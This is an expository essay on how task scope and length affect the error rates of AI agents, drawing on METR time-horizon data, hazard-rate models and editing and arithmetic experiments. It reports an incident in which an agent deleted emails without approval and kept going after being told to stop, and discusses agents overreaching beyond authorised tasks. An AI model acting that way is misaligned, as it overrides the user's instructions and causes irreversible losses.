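# Does a wider scope raise the error rate of autonomous decision systems?

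## What scope and error rate mean

An autonomous decision system is software that acts or judges cases without a person approving each decision. Banks and welfare agencies use such systems to flag suspected fraud, and armed forces use them to propose targets. Since late 2024, companies have also sold systems built on large language models that sort email, book travel and write code. A common worry about all of them is that the more a system has to decide, the more often it gets things wrong.

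In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the broad claim that risks to people, including inaccuracy, grow as users give up more control. In their account, a model's mistakes lead first to a badly chosen tool and then, in multi-step systems, to errors that cause further errors. They base this view on a review of products and earlier literature, and do not measure error rates.

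Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, as saying that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps turns chaotic over a workflow of 20. If the steps fail independently, the chance of completing the workflow without an error is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. The error rate per step stays at 5% throughout. Whether a wider scope raises the error rate in this example therefore depends on whether we count workflows with errors or errors per step. The meaning of scope also varies. Mitchell and colleagues mean the control that users hand over, while Anadkat means the number of steps. The claim can't be tested until both "scope" and "error rate" are defined.

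### LLM agents in brief

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, and by itself it only produces more text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how other software turns an LLM into an agent. The model writes a plan, the software carries out an action, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats. They call the program that runs this loop the harness, and the extra tools and memory around it the scaffold. They use "plan" to mean only text that would count as planning if a person had written it.

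If the task is to move a meeting, the model writes a command that opens the calendar, the harness runs it and returns the entries, and the model writes the next command. Any of these commands may change something real. How often a person reviews a command before it runs is a setting, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that products range from asking for approval of every action to asking for none. Definitions of an agent also vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, whereas Reid and colleagues require the loop of commands and results.

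### The five parts of scope

*Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation, defines scope as the set of tasks that an agent has authority to perform. This definition combines things that can grow separately, so scope needs to be split up, much as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) split "agency" into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A Go-playing program, for example, can have high autonomy and little generality, because it chooses every move by itself but does nothing except play Go.

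A user might first ask an assistant to move one meeting, and a month later ask it to manage the whole calendar. The assistant's scope may have widened in five ways.

Task length is the number of steps in a task, or the working time a human would need to complete it. Moving a meeting takes three or four steps. Rearranging a week around a cancelled flight takes dozens, and many of them are dependent steps, which means the rest of the task relies on their success.

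Openness of instruction is how much the wording leaves unsaid. "Move my ten o'clock with Anna to Wednesday at ten" names the action and its object. "Clear some space this week" doesn't say which meetings can be removed, or whether they can be removed permanently. Any delegation involves some openness. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people describe a task in a few words, and so hand over considerable discretion about how to do it.

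The range of conditions is the set of circumstances in which the system has to work. A system that handles one office, one time zone and one brand of calendar software has a narrow range. The range widens if the system must also handle colleagues in São Paulo and a client whose software sends garbled invitations, even if its instruction stays the same.

The population judged is the number and mix of cases the system judges. An assistant that separates one manager's wanted invitations from unwanted ones might judge 20 a day. The same assistant used across a large company would judge thousands a day, from many kinds of senders.

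Reach of authority is what the system may do without asking. The assistant might only propose a new time, or it might send the change itself, cancel on clients and pay for the room. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as a design decision that developers can make without changing the system's capabilities or surroundings.

A request to manage the whole calendar widens all five at once, so everyday experience is a poor guide to any one of them. In other systems they vary separately. A fraud filter may judge ten million people in a single step each, while a coding agent may work for a day on one program without judging anyone.

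### Ways of counting errors

The human reliability handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines error probability as the number of times a particular kind of error happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. The handbook avoids the phrase "error rate" because some readers take a rate to mean something per hour. The phrase is fine if the unit is stated.

An error rate can be measured per step, per task or per case. A rate per step divides errors by the number of actions the system took. A rate per task is the share of whole jobs that end with a wrong outcome, however many steps went right. A rate per case divides errors by the number of claims, people or images the system judged. One rate can't be converted into another without more information. In the handbook's example, a technician calibrates two gauges and gets each wrong 5% of the time, but gets the second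 wrong 20% of the time after a mistake on the first. Working out how often the whole job fails requires the 20% figure as well as the 5%.

Two more measures matter when a system picks cases out of a population. The false discovery share is the proportion of flags that are wrong. Expected loss is the error rate times the cost of an error, added up over all cases. Suppose a program checks expense claims, missing 1% of the false ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. A firm first runs it on 100 claims that an auditor finds suspicious, 50 of which are false, and then on all 10,000 of the year's claims, 100 of which are false. Each error costs $50, and errors are independent.

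| Measure | 100 suspicious claims | All 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per claim | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one error | 63% | almost 100% |
| False discovery share | 1% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $50 | $5,000 |

The program is as accurate in the right-hand column as in the left, so a headline about a hundred errors where there used to be one would be true but misleading. The false discovery share has risen, however, because honest claims now far outnumber false ones. Half of the claims the firm queries are in order, and the people who filed them have a real grievance even though the program's error rate never rose.

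Overreach, an action outside what the user authorised, should be counted separately from task completion, because an agent can finish the job and still overreach. Ji and colleagues distinguish two forms, acting on the wrong object and doing something broader or more destructive than the task required, as when an assistant frees an hour on Wednesday by cancelling the whole day. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete instructions, likewise scores completion and compliance separately and counts a run as a success only if both hold. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and complies in 90% of them could therefore have a success rate anywhere from 80% to 90%. The overreach rate also depends on which runs are counted. Ji and colleagues present the same percentages as shares of all runs in their abstract, but as shares of the runs in which the agent acted in their introduction.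 If an agent stops to ask in half its runs and oversteps in 60% of the rest, its overreach rate is 30% of all runs but 60% of the runs in which it acted.

An error is also distinct from its consequences. In the NRC's example, an operator spills coffee on the floor, missing the control panel. The spill is still an error, and a warning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity when it does, on a scale where a minor breach scores 0.25 and a grave one 1. An agent with minor breaches in 10% of tasks and an agent with grave breaches in 2.5% both score 0.025, although the first errs four times as often. Rabanser and colleagues leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a catastrophe that happens 1% of the time. A wider reach of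 authority may change only the consequences of errors, not their rate. An assistant that picks a bad meeting slot 2% of the time does little damage while it only proposes times. If it can send invitations and cancel meetings, its error rate is still 2%, but its mistakes now reach clients.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether narrowing the scope would reduce errors. *AM-Bench* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in one of three runs on every task, and another that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks. Both have a success rate of 33%. Users can bring the second agent's error rate close to zero by restricting it to the tasks it does well, but restricting the first agent to any subset of the tasks would not lower its error rate.

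### Prediction and causation

If errors per task rise with scope, scope may cause them, or it may be correlated with something else that does. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, complains that researchers commonly conflate causal explanation with prediction, and *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on health research, compares the two to treatment and prognosis, respectively. An insurer pricing an agent's mistakes needs only a forecast, and scope may predict them well enough. But a manager who divides a wide task into narrow ones to reduce mistakes is assuming that scope causes them. If wide tasks fail because they contain hard parts, those parts will remain after the task is divided.

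Difficulty is the obvious rival explanation, since a job that takes a person all day is usually harder, as well as longer, than a ten-minute job. Unfamiliarity is another. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes how models do well on inputs that resemble their training data and can fail on others. For example, a program that learned to recognise insects in natural photographs may miss an insect on an unusual background because it learned to associate insects with leaves. Wide tasks are plausibly rarer in training data than narrow ones, though it is hard to say how much rarer.

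The error rate also depends on whether mistakes are counted before or after people correct them. *Minimal Oversight* separates an agent's raw success from its success after human corrections, and the gap can be large. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. If an agent got 5% of its actions wrong at every level of complexity, and people caught every mistake in the actions they were involved in, 0.65% of actions would go wrong uncorrected on the simplest tasks and 1.65% on the highly complex ones. The rate of uncorrected errors would more than double even though the agent's own error rate stayed the same.

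Whether scope caused that increase depends on why supervision decreased. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and in that case widening the task does let more errors through. It also suggests that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom anyway, and in that case the wider scope didn't cause the increase.

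### Ranking the evidence

Paired comparisons, in which the same system faces the same case and the researcher changes one feature, provide the strongest evidence. Ji and colleagues wrote 69 software-maintenance tasks in 32 wordings each and kept the environment, tools and scoring fixed, so any systematic difference in behaviour must come from the wording. *AM-Bench* runs the same task with full and with incomplete instructions. To study task length, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, runs one task at two lengths and compares only the opening steps that both versions share. Such tests are artificial. Ji and colleagues produced 31 of each task's 32 wordings by mechanical substitution, and people at work may not phrase things that way. A paired comparison can therefore show that an effect exists but may not accurately measure its size in an office.

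Before-and-after comparisons of one system are hard to interpret when more than its scope has changed. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate of its coding agent on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have failed less often as it was given more freedom, but better models, a better product or more practised users could each have produced these results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that researchers vary the model, the interface, the memory and the number of retries independently where they can, but few companies upgrade their software that way.

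Comparisons across different tasks are the easiest to collect. They are useful for forecasting but provide only weak evidence about causes, because tasks that differ in scope also differ in many other ways. Zhao shows that researchers cannot separate what happens within a task from how the tasks differ using only a curve of success against task length, however precisely it is measured.

The last kind of evidence is the single incident. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent suggest deletions in a small test inbox and wait for her approval. This worked for weeks. When she connected her real inbox, the agent started deleting without approval and continued after she told it to stop. Yue says, in an account quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that the real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait for approval.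 The extent of the damage is uncertain. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. The case shows one way a wider task can go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counted the large inboxes in which nothing went wrong.

Even thousands of such stories can't give an error rate without the number of tasks attempted. Mittal and colleagues found 4,367 posts describing failures among 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. That is 2.7% of posts, which doesn't estimate the share of tasks that fail, and they use the posts only to learn which kinds of failure occur. When they surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, so the worst errors may be the least likely to reach Reddit.

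## How success falls as a task gets longer

Anadkat's figure of 36% comes from the simplest model of how length affects success. Suppose a task has H steps, an agent gets each step right with probability r, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps succeed or fail independently, their probabilities multiply, so the agent completes the task with probability r^H.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90% of its 10-step tasks, 37% of its 100-step tasks and 0.7% of its 500-step tasks. Halving its error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete at any given success rate. At 99% per step it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and at 99.5% it has an even chance of completing a 138-step task. To complete 99% of its 500-step tasks, it could get only about one step in 50,000 wrong.

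The model underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. If the agent errs in 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do harm, it completes 90% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Errors also cluster, as with the NRC technician's two gauges. An agent that misreads a request may take 30 wrong steps in one task and none in the next ten. For a given error rate per step, clustering leaves more tasks free of errors than r^H predicts.

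H is also hard to use in practice because nobody knows it in advance. One agent may fix a bug in 5 commands and another in 50. To compare success across task lengths, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the route an agent takes, so they usually use the time a person would need to do the task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, built the best-known measure of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Others take eight hours or more, such as speeding up a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each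 task's length. For 21 tasks they estimated the length instead. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and software scored every attempt.

The last stage fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which assumes that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. Here t is the task's human time, h is a length specific to the agent, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. For example, if an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 1, its odds on a 15-minute task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Its odds on a two-hour task are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

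Those round numbers are close to the state of the art in March 2025, when METR published its first results. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% ones. The gap was still there for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, relays METR's figures for that model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A manager who would accept one failure in five, but not one in two, therefore had to hand over much shorter tasks. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the specific task lengths are out of date.

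According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can run. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

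METR also restricts what counts as one task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The typical long task in its collection is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem. Because the steps in such work depend on one another, the measure is useful for studying task length but of little use for studying how well a system judges a large population.

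The human times come from people new to the job, so a reader who compares the agents with an experienced employee will overestimate them. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success matched the rate predicted from the contractors' times. A repair that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half.

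### Constant and declining hazards

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) restates the r^H model, treating each minute a human would need for the task as a step. He proposes that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, stays constant. Under this model, success falls exponentially with task length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. Its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that would be 19 minutes, reasonably close to the 15 minutes METR measured.

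Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The transcripts Kwa and colleagues read give some support to the second point for older models. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32 failed runs, though it gave up too early in 16.

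Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord's paper gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. The model requires squaring the rate at each doubling, which gives 0.4%, so people exceeded the prediction by much more than he supposed.

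By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying when things fail. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/h)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's earlier model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the hazard four hours into a task is a third of what it was after 15 minutes.

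The table applies three curves to an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks. For METR's curve, β is 1, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons almost exactly.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
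| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

With a declining hazard, long tasks succeed more often than the constant-hazard model predicts, and short tasks succeed less often. A 15-minute task fails 26% of the time when k is 0.6, against 16% with a constant hazard. Splitting a long task into pieces can therefore make it less likely to succeed. With a constant hazard, four 15-minute pieces have the same 50% chance of all succeeding as the original one-hour task. When k is 0.6, the chance is only 30%, if each piece behaves like a fresh 15-minute task and nobody corrects the results in between.

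Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give another reason to doubt that every extra minute adds the same risk. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming any particular relation between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is for an AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas under a constant hazard an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily. An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than an increase from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

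The declining-hazard (Weibull) curve and METR's logistic curve are hard to tell apart over the middle of the table, and Ord reports that the logistic fits slightly better. They differ more where reliability is high. At one minute, the failure rate is 6% on the Weibull curve and 2% on the logistic, and Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. For the agent in the table, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds with a constant hazard and 3 seconds with k at 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. So the data don't show how long a task can safely be when a user can accept at most one failure in a hundred.

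A declining hazard also doesn't prove that an agent grows steadier as it works. METR's curve combines different tasks, some of which are harder per minute than others. Ord pointed out in 2025 that averaging over such a mixture makes the hazard appear to decline even if it is constant within every task. If half the tasks had a half-life of four hours and half had one of 15 minutes, average success would be 45% at one hour, 36% at two and 25% at four. A single constant hazard starting from 45% at one hour would give 20% at two and 4% at four. GPT-5 always completed some tasks and never completed others, which suggests that METR's collection is a mixture of this kind. The curves describe how success varies with length but don't establish whether length causes the failures.

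### Damage over a long editing job

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, followed single jobs as they grew longer, which METR's comparison of separate tasks can't do. They took real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation and Python code, and wrote pairs of editing instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, the first might tell the model to split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second to merge the files again in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so damage can be measured by comparing the result with the original. A scoring program for each field ignores harmless changes, such as rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg, and penalises real ones, such as changing it to 800 g.

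The main test runs ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, each starting from the previous one's output. The documents are short, at 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. For six of them, the table shows the share of content that survived and the share that would have survived if every round trip had damaged the same proportion of the remaining content as the first.

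| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | After 20, at the initial rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94% | 73% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 72% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 92% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT 4o | 46% | 15% | under 1% |

The three best models lost an average of a quarter of the content, and the average across all 19 models was half. Python was the exception, with 17 of the models losing almost nothing. The researchers' standard for delegated work was a score of at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

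GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after the first round trip and 16 points apart after the tenth. A short trial would have missed this difference, which is a problem for anyone who tests an agent on a brief job before trusting it with a long one.

A few large drops caused about 80% of the total damage. Laban and colleagues call these critical failures and define them as drops of at least ten points in one round trip. For GPT 5.4, 14% of jobs had had a critical failure after the first round trip and 55% after the tenth. If the chance had stayed at 14% per round trip, the second figure would have been 78%. Among jobs still free of critical failures, the chance of a first one fell to about 5% per round trip in the second half of the test. A Weibull curve through the first and last figures has a k of about 0.73, which is fairly close to the value Hamilton found for very different work. Here too,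 easy documents probably explain part of the decline in risk, because a Python file is more likely than a page of music to reach the tenth round trip without a critical failure.

The damage continued, though more slowly, when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60%. Reaching that length required reusing the same edits, and the models still introduced new errors when repeating instructions they had already carried out.

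Larger documents degraded more, and the gap grew with the number of interactions. GPT 5.4 preserved 97% of a 1,000-token document after two interactions and 90% of a 10,000-token one. After 20 interactions, the figures were 91% and 60%. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 72% to 78%.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, by 6 points on average, though GPT 5.4 lost only 3. Tools can let a model search and replace text instead of rewriting the whole file, but these models mostly used them to rewrite files anyway. The harness was also basic, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a better product.

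Newer models have overtaken these, too. Within the study, the final score rose from 15% for GPT 4o to 72% for GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later. The best current models may well lose much less than a quarter of a document, but no one has run the test on them yet.

### Longer horizons since 2025

METR's horizons have grown so quickly that its tasks could barely measure them. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, starting from two seconds for GPT-2. The 80% horizon doubled about as fast. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in early 2026 METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only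 guesses at how long a person would take.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. If an agent completes nearly every task in a set, the results give little information about where it would start to fail.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection adds tasks that would take people far longer, and also more open-ended tasks, on which models remain weaker. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that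 this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is well past the old 16-hour limit, so the figure depends on the new tasks and on METR's estimates of how long they take people.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

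Ordinary work may be much harder for AI agents than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. He had to estimate the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. It is still plausible that the benchmark horizons are longer, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

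Errors have become much rarer on tasks of a fixed length. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours replaces one with a horizon of one hour, failures on one-hour tasks drop from 50% to between 2% and 7%, depending on which of the three curves applies. The new agent still fails half the time on 40-hour tasks. Ord observed that k had hardly changed as models improved, which means that each generation stretched the curve towards longer tasks with little change in its shape. Users who lengthen their tasks as fast as the horizon grows will therefore see no fall in the error rate per task.

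If time horizons double every 3.6 months, users who need 99% reliability on tasks of a given length have to wait about 22 months longer than users who need only 50%, assuming a constant hazard. If k is 0.6, they have to wait about three years longer.

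## Whether length itself causes the failures

Longer tasks also tend to be harder and less familiar, so testing whether length itself causes failures would require lengthening a task while keeping everything else the same. METR's success curves can't isolate the effect of length because they come from separate tasks, each with a single length.

Zhao shows that such a curve reveals little about how the hazard changes during a task. In the earlier mixture of tasks with half-lives of 15 minutes and four hours, the average hazard falls only because runs on the hard tasks fail sooner. After an hour, 93% of the runs still going are on easy tasks. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any logistic curve of METR's type with β at or below 1, and any Weibull curve with k at or below 1. Hamilton's fits, which persuaded Ord that hazards decline during a task, are Weibull curves of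 this kind.

The hazard could even be rising within every task. If tasks differ enough in difficulty, a curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task k of at least β. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.8, so the model might become less error-prone, stay the same or become more error-prone as it works. More data of the same sort wouldn't show which.

A manager also can't tell from the curve whether to split up a long task. The earlier estimate of a 30% chance that four 15-minute pieces all succeed applies to four average 15-minute tasks from METR's collection. The quarters of a particular one-hour task may be easier or harder.

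### What repeated runs add

METR's agents tried each task several times, which gives some of the missing information. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If it always solved some of them and never solved the others, two runs on the same task would both succeed 50% of the time. If it had an even chance on every task, both runs would succeed only 25% of the time. How often both runs actually succeed therefore shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and how much of the curve's shape comes from mixing easier and harder tasks.

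In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the hazard throughout, and all tasks share the same k. If S is the success curve for single runs, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task of length t is

S(2^(1/k) × t).

Requiring two runs to both succeed doubles the total hazard. This is equivalent to making the task twice as long if the hazard is constant, but only 1.4 times as long if the hazard rises with k at 2. For a curve with a β of 0.8, two runs at the 50% horizon would both succeed 36% of the time with a constant hazard and 43% of the time with k at 2.

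When Zhao applied this method to METR's records, the strongest models appeared to have rising hazards. For the five strongest in METR's first data release, the estimates of k ranged from 2.2 to 4.1, and all five confidence intervals excluded a constant hazard. Nine of the ten strongest models in the second release gave the same result, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that runs fail independently, which can't be confirmed from the records.

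Even a perfect estimate of k would describe what happens within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. It may handle the first 24 steps equally well in both and then do badly on the rest, or the longer task may make every step harder, including the first 24. METR's data record only whether the whole task succeeded, so both explanations fit, and no statistical method can distinguish them without a record of what happened partway through.

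### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao collected such records in four experiments. The prompt gave a starting number and two lists, and the model had to repeatedly multiply the number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version, so any systematic difference in accuracy on the first 24 steps must come from the longer task around them. Each experiment used 100 new chains with eight runs at each length. Zhao wrote down the main tests before collecting the data but did not register them externally.

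In all four of Zhao's experiments, the model was less accurate on the same opening steps when it was asked for twice as many steps in total. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 24-step runs and 573 of 800 48-step runs, a drop of 15.5 points. In two more experiments on the same model, the drops ranged from 9.5 to 14 points. The fourth experiment used another open model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when it was asked for 96.

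A longer chain has both longer lists in the prompt and more steps to carry out. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so Zhao measured its effect too. The table divides the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, between the three changes. The second row also includes the effect of removing the extra sentence. The parts add up to the total, apart from rounding.

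| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More steps requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Extra sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists did the most harm to both models, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt for Qwen3-8B. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B in this experiment and a small effect of 3.7 points in an earlier experiment. Asking for more steps clearly hurt gpt-oss-20b. Part of that model's loss came from long runs that ended without a readable answer, but the drop is still 8 points when all such runs are excluded.

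In many of the errors, the model seems to have read the wrong entry in the list. Across Qwen3-8B's chains, 68% of first errors matched the answer the model would have got by reading an entry one or two places away. For entries five or six places away, the figure was 38%, which gives a rough idea of how often single-digit answers match by chance. Zhao devised this test after seeing the data, and it doesn't show whether the longer list or the longer reasoning that came with it caused these errors.

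Risk also grew during the long runs. If the second half of a chain were no riskier than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, it was on average 50 percentage points below that square, so the risk must have risen in at least some chains. This comparison uses steps 24 and 48 of the same runs and doesn't need the prefix assumption.

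Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate number. Its failure rate dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step chain. The restart removed both the first half of the lists and the model's own earlier reasoning, so either could have caused the errors. Splitting the task worked for this puzzle, provided that someone supplied the correct intermediate number.

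These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about an agent repairing software. But a much stronger model has a related problem. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated questions into one prompt, using only questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three on their own. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on graduate-level science questions when they came ten at a time. The models reasoned less about each question as the batch grew. Typically, a question in a batch of ten got about 29% of the reasoning it got alone, and the questions that needed long reasoning were affected most. The loss can also be slight. On the full set of science questions, including those it sometimes got wrong, Opus 5 scored 89.5% when they came one at a time and 88.7% when they came in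 batches of six.

Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per step on the long version of Zhao's chains than on the short one, so shorter reasoning doesn't obviously explain the failures there. Length probably causes errors in more than one way.

### Step count and context length

As an agent works, it usually accumulates both steps and text in its context, which is everything the model reads before each reply. Software can trim the text but often can't remove the steps, so it matters which of the two causes the failures. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on processing many separate items, such as film reviews. Performance declined slightly at around 20 to 100 items and collapsed beyond that, and the number of items affected the results more than the length of the text.

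In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text, using tasks with up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances or editing a short string. The model received the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single prompt. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 with the full history, 0.50 with the shortened history and 0.67 in a single prompt. Since shortening the history made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline.

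That conclusion is too strong. Shortening the history also removed some of the agent's earlier work, and losing useful information could have outweighed any benefit of a shorter history. Zhao's lists did harm with only 144 extra tokens, so a prompt's content can matter even when the prompt is not long. Mittal's result better supports the practical warning that cutting an agent's history to save money can make the agent less reliable.

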